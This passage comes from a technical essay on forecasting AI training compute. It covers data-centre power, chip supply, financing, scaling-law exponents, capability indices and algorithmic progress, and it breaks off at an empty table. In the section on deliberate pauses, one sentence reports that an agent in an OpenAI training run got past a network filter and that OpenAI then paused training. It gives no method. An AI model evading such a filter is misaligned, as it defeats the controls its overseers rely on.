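The sites that Epoch AI tracks have taken between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power. Epoch AI's list of future sites includes only those where construction has begun, so it is a fair guide to the next year or two but a poor one after that. The largest planned site on the list, a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, which implies growth of only about 1.5 times a year from Colossus 2 today. However, a developer could still start a larger site in 2027 and finish it by 2028 at the fastest pace on record, so this is weak evidence of a slowdown.

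Planned dates also slip. When Epoch AI launched the database in late 2025, it expected Meta's Prometheus site to pass 1 GW of facility power in May 2026 and Abilene to do so in July. If facility power is 1.3 times IT power, Abilene reached 1 GW on 1 November, while Prometheus, with 676 MW of IT power, was still at about 880 MW in late November. When the plan is for power to double every year, a six-month delay leaves power 29% below the plan.

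Grid access is one reason for delay. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that on 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity transmission in the United States, ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres. Developers can avoid part of the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity on site. But the most recent American power stations above 3 GW took around five years to build, and Epoch AI estimated that even a rapid expansion based on gas or solar power takes three to five years from the decision to expand.

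### Chips and the remaining headroom

A developer with a powered building still needs chips to put in it. According to Epoch AI, advanced packaging (the step that joins processor and memory into one unit) and high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip production in 2025, but the supply of processors did not.

So far the leading developers have outgrown the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year through 2025, when the world's stock of AI chips tripled. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies start with 20% and keep growing fourfold a year while the world's stock triples annually, they will double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five.

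After that, their growth can't exceed the world's. To sustain growth of 4 times a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. This slowdown is the most predictable of the bends in P(t), because it follows from the growth rates alone. Its date is less certain, and competition from Google, Meta and others for the same chips would make it earlier.

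Developers can also rent capacity from one another. Anthropic has agreed to take over all of Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI, along with part of Colossus 2. This raises Anthropic's P(t) abruptly without adding any new chips, and lowers the power SpaceXAI can use. A forecaster who adds up projections for several companies has to count each site only once.

### Finance

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical 1 GW data centre costs $38 billion up front. At that price, someone would have to invest about $150 billion for a company to go from 2 to 6 GW in a year. Capital spending by the five largest builders of data centres (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so more of the money has to come from lenders.

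Lenders have been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines the $50 billion expansion that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's chips, which Anthropic will lease, and $15.2 billion for five sites with 1.43 GW of capacity. Broadcom, which supplies the chip systems, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the remaining $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

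Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The evidence supports that for the next year or two, but it is weaker beyond that because it comes from one developer borrowing during a boom, with help from suppliers that profit from the sale. Those suppliers could not keep guaranteeing ever larger debts. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion and then $16.8 billion over the first three quarters of 2026, but Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) points out that the company could struggle to pay for the computing it has already ordered if demand levels off.

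Even then, growth in P(t) would slow only after a delay. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. According to IBTimes UK, Reuters reported that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. A developer that has to pay for chips anyway has a strong incentive to keep them running. A shortage of money would therefore reduce new orders first and slow the growth in power more than a year later.

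### Deliberate pauses

Developers can also stop training while the power stays on. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning on its latest models that was intended for deployment. It wrote in *Path to Astra* that it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models.

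Neither announcement gives the number of chips affected. The August pause covered one kind of training, and OpenAI could have used the freed chips for pre-training, experiments or serving customers. Epoch AI was testing a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November, but this doesn't show when OpenAI resumed training or how much it had lost.

### Entering a plateau or a pause in the integral

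For a plateau, let power grow at a continuous rate p until it reaches a ceiling:

P(s) = min(P₀ · e^(ps), P_max).

If growth stops at time T and efficiency keeps improving at a continuous rate a, the integral splits into two parts that have simple solutions:

C(t) = C₀ + E₀P₀ · (e^((a+p)T) − 1)/(a + p) + E₀P₀ · e^((a+p)T) · (e^(a(t−T)) − 1)/a.

The middle term covers the years of growth, and the last term covers the plateau. Consider a developer that has 100 MW for training, a stock of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the throughput of the H100 facility. Its power has been doubling every year, and each year's new chips perform 1.3 times as many operations per joule as the previous year's. The table gives the time until its cumulative compute reaches 10²⁸ FLOP. The middle column uses the formula above, which applies the rising efficiency to all chips. The right-hand column uses the fleet calculation from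 the previous section, in which only newly bought chips are more efficient and a fifth of the installed chips retire each year.

| Power stops growing | All chips improve | Only new chips improve |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| After two years | 2.8 years | 2.9 years |
| After one year | 3.7 years | 4.3 years |
| Now | 5.4 years | 6.8 years |

A plateau in power that begins shortly before the target date adds little to the wait, because the developer has already installed most of the machines it needs. An early plateau more than doubles the wait, and it also makes it important how the model treats old chips.

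The model represents a pause by multiplying the power P by 1 − x(s), where x(s) is the share of training power that stops at time s and is zero outside the pause. The number of operations lost is the integral of x · E · P over the pause, where E is hardware efficiency. This delays the target date by roughly the number of lost operations divided by the throughput at the target date.

A short halt to training reduces cumulative compute by the target date far less than an equally long halt to construction. If the developer in the table stopped all training for the next two months but continued to install chips, it would lose about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Without a plateau, its throughput near the target date would be 12.5 times today's, so it would make up the loss in five days. If it kept training but its throughput stopped growing for two months, then resumed growing from the same level, the target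 date would slip by eight weeks.

When only operations within a recent window count, the effect of a pause depends on its timing. A pause in the middle of the run that would have reached the target delays that run by the full length of the pause, unless the developer adds chips to catch up. A pause that ended before the window began doesn't change the number of operations counted, although it may have delayed experiments that the run depends on.

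### Power, chips or dollars

A forecaster can project throughput from power, from the number of chips or from spending. If all the inputs were exact, the results would agree. In practice it makes sense to project each one and use the smallest:

throughput = min(E · P_max, N · H · U, S · F),

where P_max is the power available for training, N · H · U is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed and utilisation, S is spending on training per year, and F is the number of operations a dollar buys.

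Spending is the easiest input to find but the hardest to convert into power. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when its capacity averaged perhaps 1.25 GW, or about $13 billion per gigawatt per year. At that price, Anthropic's spending of nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 would pay for about 3 GW. But the hourly price of a chip has risen by around 30% in 2026, and if Anthropic paid the higher price on everything, it would get 2.4 GW. Some outside forecasters had expected it to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. When supply is tight, part of any growth in spending goes into higher prices, so a forecast based on dollars turns out too high.

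Chip numbers are the better input when factories can't keep up with orders, as in 2025. The link between E and P then matters a great deal. Suppose a developer can get only 100,000 chips, and a new chip model performs the same number of operations per second with 20% less electricity. E rises by 25% and P falls by 20%, so throughput doesn't change. A forecaster who raises E but leaves P on its old trend will overestimate compute.

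The same improvement does raise throughput when power is the limit, because a site with a fixed power connection can then house 25% more chips. In its 2024 report, Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint on training runs up to 2030, followed by chip manufacturing. The rise in rental prices since then fits a shortage of either, because customers who rent a working chip pay for both the chip and its electricity supply. For forecasts up to about 2028, it seems best to start with the power of sites under construction and check the result against chip production. The sites for later years don't exist yet, and how many are built will depend mostly on whether revenue can repay the cost.

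## Linking compute to a performance level

A forecaster who has projected efficiency and power still needs a rule that links compute to performance. What looks like the same improvement can require 9 to 3,000 times the starting compute, depending on which published scaling law is used.

### Deriving the exponent

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best way to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. They trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final losses with

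L(N, D) = L∞ + A · N^(−α) + B · D^(−β).

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. L∞ is the loss floor, which exists because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from limited parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. The law is usually called Chinchilla, after the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their results.

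Suppose a developer wants to divide both extra terms by a factor f. The number of parameters has to grow by f^(1/α) and the number of tokens by f^(1/β). Compute is 6ND, so it grows by

f^(1/α) · f^(1/β) = f^(1/α + 1/β).

Excess loss therefore falls as C^(−κ), where 1/κ = 1/α + 1/β, or

κ = αβ/(α + β).

This assumes that the cheapest way to lower the sum is to shrink both terms by the same factor. To check, substitute D = C/(6N) and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. The result is

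α · A · N^(−α) = β · B · D^(−β),

so with the best division of the budget, the two terms stay in the same ratio at any amount of compute. The law then needs only one variable:

L(C) = L∞ + K · C^(−κ),

with K a constant. Hoffmann and colleagues report α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and their unrounded values give a κ of 0.155.

The expression α/(α + β) in the appendix to Lu's 2025 paper describes how fast the optimal number of training tokens grows with compute, not how fast loss falls. With the Chinchilla constants, this exponent equals 0.55. If loss fell at that rate, doubling compute would remove about a third of the excess loss. Lu doesn't use the expression in his forecasts, so correcting it in 2026 didn't change his earlier dates.

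### What the floor changes

Lu's 2025 exponent of 0.048 is close to the 0.050 that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found for models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Their law has no floor:

L(C) = (C₁/C)^0.050,

where C₁ is about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. They saw no sign of the trend bending, but noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

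Over the range that researchers could test in 2020, the two laws are hard to tell apart. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the Kaplan law gives a loss of 2.64 nats per token and the Chinchilla law 2.55. At 10²⁸ FLOP, they give 1.05 and 1.74. (The two groups used different text and tokenisers, so the close match at 10²⁰ FLOP is partly luck.)

The exponents differ so much because one describes the total loss and the other describes only the excess above the floor. In a law with a floor, the slope of the total loss on logarithmic axes is κ times the excess loss as a share of the total. With Chinchilla's κ of 0.155, the slope is 0.05 at a loss of 2.5 nats, where about a third of the loss is excess. It falls to 0.018 at 1.92 nats, the loss the law predicts for Chinchilla itself. A fit without a floor approximates this changing slope with a single small exponent.

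Here is how much compute each law requires to bring loss down to 68% of its starting value, the reduction in Lu's main example:

| Source of the exponent | What falls to 68% | κ | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu, 2025 | Total loss | 0.048 | 3,086 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Total loss | 0.050 | 2,240 times |
| Lu, 2026 | Excess loss | 0.063 | 456 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Excess loss | 0.155 | 12 times |

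Replacing Lu's exponent with Chinchilla's while keeping the 68% would cut the compute requirement by a factor of about 250, mostly because reducing excess loss to 68% of its value is much easier than reducing total loss to 68%. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.92 nats is only 0.23 nats above the floor. Reducing that excess to 68% takes 12 times the compute and lowers total loss by 4%. No amount of compute would lower total loss by 32%, because that would put it below the floor. Lu's 2026 paper switches to excess loss but gives no source for its κ of 0.063.

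### How well anyone knows the constants

Fitting the Chinchilla law means estimating five numbers at once. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which runs an optimiser from each of 4,500 combinations of starting values and keeps the best result. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original study's data points from a published graph and found that the reported law fitted them poorly. One of the original study's lead authors confirmed that the optimiser had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over all training runs instead of summing them.

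The refit gives a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69 and a κ of 0.178, so reducing excess loss to 68% of its original value takes 8.7 times the compute. If the errors in α and β are independent, statistical noise only varies this multiple between about 8 and 9.5.

The choice of text and tokeniser has a larger effect. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats and got an exponent of 0.093, which raises the requirement to 63 times. They used much smaller models than Hoffmann and colleagues, but their exponent agrees with the 0.092 to 0.106 that another group found with the same tokeniser and similar data. The exponent can also change within one study, as it did when Hoffmann and colleagues' curve of loss against compute bent and fits to small and large runs gave different predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence*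 (2026), a text on deep learning theory, therefore treats such laws as local empirical models.

Uncertainty about the floor also matters more as models improve. At 10²⁸ FLOP, the refitted law predicts a loss 0.028 nats above its floor, but the floor itself has a standard error of 0.03 nats. The original fit predicts a total loss 0.10 nats lower at that budget, a difference more than three times the refitted law's remaining excess. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes that with enough compute, the floor dominates completely and extrapolating the law is no longer useful to a developer.

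### Lu's target of 0.68 nats

A loss of 0.68 nats per token means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens is e^(−0.68), or 0.507. Lu's 2025 paper describes this loss as about 50% prediction accuracy, but accuracy is the share of tokens for which the model's first choice is correct, and a loss of 0.68 is compatible with almost any accuracy. If the model gave every correct token a probability of 0.507, its first choice would always be right. When the first choice is wrong, the correct token has a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that token is at least 0.693 nats. With an average loss of 0.68, the first choice could be wrong up to 98% of the time. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often each token really occurs, its accuracy is at least 51% and usually a good deal higher.

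The bigger problem is that a model may never reach this loss. Chinchilla's estimated floor is 1.69 nats, and Lu's target and his starting loss of 1.0 are both below it. The target may still be possible, because the floor applies only to that study's text and tokeniser. Shorter tokens each carry less information, so tokens 40% as long would lower the floor to about 0.68. Some text is also more predictable. Chinchilla's loss on computer code is 0.34 bits per byte, half its loss on web pages. But Lu specifies neither the text nor the tokeniser, so nobody could check whether a model had met his target.

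### Why loss is a poor measure of ability

A forecaster can avoid the problem of tokenisers by measuring loss per byte on a fixed collection of text, but it still wouldn't be clear what a model with a given loss can do. Chinchilla had the same compute budget as an older model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Its loss on web pages was only 3.5% lower, yet it scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a knowledge test covering 57 subjects. It scored 12 points higher than Gopher in college physics but five points lower in college mathematics, although its loss on mathematical text was also lower. Some of these differences are noise, because each subject has few questions, but no simple rule connects the size of a fall in loss to a gain in any particular skill.

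Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in ordinary text have little to do with whether a model can prove a theorem or fix a program. Post-training further weakens the link between loss and performance on such tasks, since it can make a model much better at them without making it better at predicting web pages.

### Capability indices and task length

The alternative is to relate compute directly to test results. A single benchmark works badly for this, because old models score near zero on hard tests and new ones get nearly everything right on easy tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale by assuming that

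score = σ(a · (c − d)),

where c is the capability of the model, d is the difficulty of the benchmark, a is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The fit covers 179 models and 1,324 scores, and puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as its Capabilities Index.

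Nothing in this procedure uses compute, so Ho and colleagues could test how the two are related. They fitted

c = k · ln C + b

to three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family the models had the same algorithms and data but different amounts of training compute. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 to capability. The families disagree, however, with a k of 0.18 for the first Llama models, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, and each estimate rests on only four models.

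To give the scale a more concrete meaning, Ho and colleagues compared it with the time horizons measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. The best fit was

time horizon = e^(3.69c − 4.58) minutes,

with an R² of 0.85, meaning that the scale accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the median R² was 0.62.

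Combining the two fits makes the time horizon proportional to C^0.62. Increasing the time horizon tenfold through compute alone would therefore take about 41 times as much compute. The multiple is 23 with Llama 2's k and 181 with Llama 3.1's. All of these models predate the reasoning models that now score highest on the scale, so applying their k to current systems is a large extrapolation.

Loss can be misleading because a small reduction in it can accompany a large gain in capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest models could use roughly 3,000 times today's training compute by 2030 if growth continued at five times a year. Starting from the compute of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, the Chinchilla law predicts that a 3,000-fold increase would lower total loss by about 5%. The same increase corresponds to a gain of 1.35 points on the capability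 scale, more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

A single scale also hides differences between skills. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists GPT-6 Astra at the top of the overall index in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads 167 to 164. Someone forecasting a particular skill needs a mapping for that skill, or at least a few points of added uncertainty.

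### Algorithmic progress as a multiplier

A forecaster can account for better algorithms by using effective compute in the scaling law or capability mapping. The algorithmic factor in effective compute, A(t), equals 1 at the start of the forecast.

For a single run, the factor should reflect the algorithms available when training began, so effective compute is A(t − d) · W(t), where W is the compute of the last d years. If algorithms improve threefold a year, using the factor's value at the end of training would overstate effective compute by a factor of 1.3 for a 78-day run and 2.3 for a nine-month run. Applying A(t) to the cumulative total would be worse, because it would treat operations from years ago as if they had used today's methods.

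Estimates of how fast A grows vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three that put it at about three to four times a year, including a guess of four by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which relates compute to task length, also falls in this range. Ho and colleagues get a higher rate from their capability scale. They find that the b of leading models rises by 0.297 a year, and the compute that would produce the same gain is

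e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 times.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate, based on the least compute any model has needed to reach a given performance level. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives an estimate at the low end, holding both the data and the model size fixed.

| Source | Growth per year | What it covers |
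|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | Algorithms alone, with fixed data and model size |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 times | Task length, including post-training |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (range 1 to 50) | Capability of leading models |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | Catching up with a level already reached, 2023 to 2025 |

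Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. The lowest figure leaves out gains from better data, and the highest is the rate for developers catching up with existing models, who can learn from those models' published methods and outputs. A developer trying to reach a new level has no such model to learn from, so the catch-up rate is too high for forecasting the frontier.

The rest comes largely from the difficulty of separating algorithms from compute, since both have grown together. If k is small, compute accounts for little of the past improvement, and algorithms must account for more. Ho and colleagues get algorithmic progress of 20 times a year with the k of Llama 3.1, and 4 times a year with that of Llama 2. A forecaster therefore has to take k and the growth of A from the same fit. Combining a k of 0.20 with algorithmic progress of 20 times a year would add 0.60 to capability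 every year without any growth in compute, but the frontier has risen by only 0.55 a year with both growing.

### Whether progress depends on scale

Using a single multiplier means assuming that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Ho and colleagues make this assumption because they lack the data to test it. Gundlach and colleagues tested it by training Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older type, with up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times less to reach 4.4 nats.

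The gap grows because loss falls faster for the Transformer. If the old algorithm's excess loss falls as C^(−κ₁) and the new one's as C^(−κ₂), the compute that gives the new algorithm the same loss is proportional to C^(κ₁/κ₂). The saving is therefore proportional to

C^(1 − κ₁/κ₂),

which is constant only if the exponents are equal. Most other changes behaved that way. Undoing four improvements made to Transformers since 2017 barely changed the exponent.

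Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. They estimate that algorithms had made training 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data, whose effects both depend on scale, account for 88% of this gain in logarithmic terms. A 2024 study led by Ho had found a factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues give the annual rates as 2.1 times for their estimate and 2.83 for Ho's, but a factor of 22,000 over the same 11 years works out at 2.5 times a year, so the two estimates are closer than those rates suggest.

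The result depends on extrapolating an exponent measured on tiny models across several orders of magnitude. Few researchers have tried to find the best way to scale an LSTM, so some of the gap could come from poor tuning. Even so, according to the forum comment *Fwiw it’s unclear to me whether epoch’s methodology would make this mistake*, Ho has since mostly endorsed the paper, including its point about how his own method handles scale-dependent changes.

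The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which algorithm serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year because the models get larger, but they are always twice as efficient as dense Transformers, so progress against that baseline is zero. A scaling law fitted to Transformers already includes their steeper exponent in κ, so a forecaster who uses one should not count that benefit again in A.

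If algorithmic progress depends on scale, it also depends on how fast compute grows. The 63% is based on compute growing 4.1 times a year. If growth slowed to 1.4 times a year, the same relationship would give only 12%. A forecast that slows the growth of power but leaves A on its old trend may therefore be too optimistic.

### Counting each improvement once

Because Lu's E(t) already includes algorithmic gains, a forecaster who also multiplies by A(t) counts them twice. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the estimate of effective compute is 27 times too high after three years.

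An improvement belongs in E if it changes the number of operations the chips perform per joule, and in A if it changes the number needed to reach a given performance level. FlashAttention belongs in E because it saves time and energy without changing the number of operations, while better data and tokenisers belong in A.

Algorithmic progress can also enter through the capability mapping. A forecaster might divide the frontier's yearly gain of 0.55 by ln 5, since compute grows fivefold a year, and get a k of 0.34. This is twice the k that Ho and colleagues found within model families, because it includes the gains from algorithms over the same period. The higher k works for a forecast in which compute and algorithms both continue to improve as before, provided the forecaster doesn't also multiply by A. If compute slows while algorithms keep improving, the forecast will overstate the slowdown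 in capability.

### Post-training and test-time compute

Lu expects similar laws to hold after pre-training because studies have found regular scaling in reinforcement learning and in test-time compute, the operations a model uses to work on an answer. A simple power law can't fully describe this scaling, because developers usually judge post-training by the share of problems a model solves, which can't exceed 100%.

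Until there is an agreed law, the simplest option is to treat a new training method as a jump in A. Ho and Berg, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Epoch AI considers it as big an improvement as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Nobody can predict when the next such jump will come. Ho and colleagues found that extending the trend as of September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

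Their data also suggest that the yearly rise in capability about doubled in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69. The first reasoning models came out some months later, so they can't be the only cause. The evidence for an acceleration is modest, since the same method falsely detected one in 38% of simulations that had none.

Test-time compute is harder to include, because C(t) doesn't count it. A model that thinks for longer or tries a problem several times can do better without any more training. Suppose it makes k independent attempts and a program can recognise a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. Real tests mix easy and hard problems, though. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is

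∫ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1), taken from p = 0 to 1,

which for large k is a power law with an exponent of 1. Doubling the attempts then halves the failures, a far better return than any of the exponents for training. But problems that the model can never solve put a floor under the failure rate, and many useful tasks have no program that can check the answer.

A target such as "solves 80% of these problems" is incomplete without a limit on attempts or on compute per answer. If developers raise that limit over time, a mapping from training compute to benchmark scores will overstate the effect of training, because some of the gains will have come from more attempts or longer thinking.

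## Solving for the date and its uncertainty

Once a forecaster has chosen a compute target, C*, the date follows from one equation. If throughput grows at a constant continuous rate r, the developer adds E₀P₀ · (e^(rt) − 1)/r operations by time t. The total reaches the target when

C₀ + E₀P₀ · (e^(rt) − 1)/r = C*,

and solving for t gives

t = (1/r) · ln(1 + r · (C* − C₀)/(E₀P₀)).

The fraction (C* − C₀)/(E₀P₀) is the number of years that today's machines would need to perform the remaining operations. As r approaches zero, t approaches this number, because ln(1 + x) is close to x when x is small. When growth is rapid, t depends mainly on the logarithm of this number. If throughput shrinks, so that r is negative, the total stays below C₀ + E₀P₀/|r| and never reaches a target at or above that level.

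For a target of M times the starting stock, the same equation becomes

t = (1/r) · ln(1 + r · h · (M − 1)),

where h is the stock in years. If the target is a loss, the scaling law supplies M. Reducing excess loss to a fraction y of its present value takes M = y^(−1/κ).

### From 100 megawatts to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Suppose the owner of the 100 MW facility wants to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that the supply of chips would allow a single run of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2030, so this target is near the low end. The facility starts with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and performs 7.9 × 10²⁶ a year.

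Cumulative training compute would take 253 years to reach the target if efficiency and power stayed constant. It would take 13.2 years if efficiency grew by a factor of 1.4 each year at constant power, and 5.4 years if power also doubled every year.

These dates are for the total across all runs. On the recent-window count, which approximates the largest single run, the target takes longer to reach:

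| Operations counted | Nothing improves | Efficiency grows 1.4 times a year | Power also doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs, including the starting stock | 253 years | 13.2 years | 5.4 years |
| Last nine months | Never | 17.7 years | 6.0 years |
| Last three months | Never | 20.7 years | 6.8 years |

After 5.4 years the owner has performed 2 × 10²⁹ training operations, but no model has received that many. A forecaster who takes the target from a scaling law should use one of the lower rows. Even those rows assume that all the training power goes into one run. If the run gets only half the power, the date is later by one doubling time of throughput, which is eight months in the right-hand column and about two years in the middle one.

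The 13.2-year estimate also assumes that every chip becomes more efficient. The wait is 15.2 years if only newly bought chips improve, a fifth of the fleet retires each year, and power had been doubling until now. The 5.4-year estimate doesn't change, because the fleet's average efficiency grows as fast as that of new chips while power keeps doubling. But after 5.4 years the facility would draw 4.2 GW, more than three times the draw of the largest site in late 2026.

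### When growth changes along the way

The closed formula works only if r is constant, and there are good reasons to expect r to fall. Epoch AI argues that investors facing uncertain returns will wait to see how each product does before they pay for the next expansion, and that larger projects take longer to get from the first decision to a finished model.

For a changing growth rate, the forecaster can divide the future into short periods and add up the operations in each. If throughput starts a year at F and grows by a factor G during it, the year adds

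F · (G − 1)/ln G

operations. Suppose power at the facility doubles for three years, grows 1.5 times a year for two, and then grows 1.2 times a year, while efficiency grows 1.4 times a year throughout.

| Year | Growth of throughput | Throughput at start (FLOP/year) | Operations added | Total at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 times | 7.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁷ |
| 2 | 2.8 times | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 3.9 × 10²⁷ | 5.7 × 10²⁷ |
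| 3 | 2.8 times | 6.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 1.7 × 10²⁸ |
| 4 | 2.1 times | 1.7 × 10²⁸ | 2.6 × 10²⁸ | 4.2 × 10²⁸ |
| 5 | 2.1 times | 3.6 × 10²⁸ | 5.4 × 10²⁸ | 9.6 × 10²⁸ |
| 6 | 1.7 times | 7.6 × 10²⁸ | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 1.96 × 10²⁹ |

The total passes 2 × 10²⁹ about ten days into the seventh year, some seven months later than with uninterrupted growth.

A common shortcut is to multiply each year's starting throughput by one year. Here that gives 6.5 years instead of 6.0, because it leaves out growth within the year. With monthly steps, the shortcut is off by only about two weeks, which is good enough for any forecast of this kind.

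### Lu's scenarios

Lu's 2025 paper applies the relative form of the equation to five scenarios. All aim for a loss of 0.68, with κ = 0.048, constant power and h set to one year. The reference case starts at a loss of 1.0 after a year on 100,000 chips, so it needs 3,086 times its starting compute. (The 20.0 years quoted earlier for this case came from rounding the multiple to 3,000.)

| Scenario | Chips at the start | γ | Lu's figure | Recalculated |
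|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unfold in Space" | about 300 million | 0 | 1 year | 1 year |
| "Unfold in Time" | 100,000 | 0 | 3,000 years | 3,085 years |
| "Baseline" | 100,000 | 0.5 | 20 years | 20.1 years |
| "Turtle" | 10,000 | 3 | 5 years | 5.3 years |
| "Hare" | 150,000 | 2 | 5 years | 5.7 years |

The first two rows show the effect of having no efficiency gains. Lu compares the power for 300 million chips to the electricity use of a continent. At 1,560 W each, the chips would need about 470 GW, close to the average output of all US power stations combined.

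The last two rows are meant to show that a small cluster with fast efficiency gains can keep up with a large one, but both contain an error. Lu describes the Turtle's γ of 3 as tripling every year, but it means three doublings a year, which multiplies efficiency by eight each year and by 64,000 over 5.3 years. If efficiency really tripled each year, the Turtle would need 9.5 years, almost four more than the Hare.

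The Hare's slip is in its starting loss. Lu gives 0.95, but 1.5 times the reference compute lowers a loss of 1.0 only to

1.5^(−0.048) = 0.98.

A starting loss of 0.95 would take about 290,000 chips. With Lu's figure, the Hare would finish after 5.3 years, at the same time as the Turtle. The correction moves the Hare's finish to 5.7 years.

The scenarios still correctly show that a head start in hardware is worth much less when efficiency improves quickly. Under the formula, a tenfold larger cluster brings the date forward by about ln 10/r years, which is 1.1 years when γ is 3 and 6.6 years when γ is 0.5. But the scenarios include no reason why a developer with a tenth of the chips would get a higher γ than its rival, and which developer finishes first depends on that assumption.

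### Which inputs move the date

The scaling exponent can matter as much as the efficiency-doubling rate. Here is the time to reduce loss to 68% of its starting value with each of the exponents from the previous section, keeping h at one year:

| κ | Compute needed | Time at γ = 0.5 | Time at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.048 (Lu, 2025) | 3,086 times | 20.1 years | 6.0 years |
| 0.063 (Lu, 2026) | 456 times | 14.6 years | 4.7 years |
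| 0.093 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 63 times | 9.0 years | 3.2 years |
| 0.155 (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 12 times | 4.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 0.178 (Besiroglu and colleagues) | 8.7 times | 3.8 years | 1.8 years |

The first row is about total loss and the others are about excess loss, so the table shows only what happens if a forecaster keeps the 68% and changes the exponent. For a distant target, the date is roughly

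t ≈ [ln(1/y)/κ + ln(rh)]/r.

The exponent and the growth rate both divide the first term, while h appears only inside a logarithm.

A target in FLOP already accounts for the exponent, so uncertainty about the exponent appears as uncertainty about C*. The next table varies the inputs of the 100 MW example one at a time. It uses an efficiency growth factor of 1.3 a year, the middle of the range that the hardware evidence supports. This moves the central date from 5.4 to 5.7 years.

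| Input | Range | Date |
|---|---|---|
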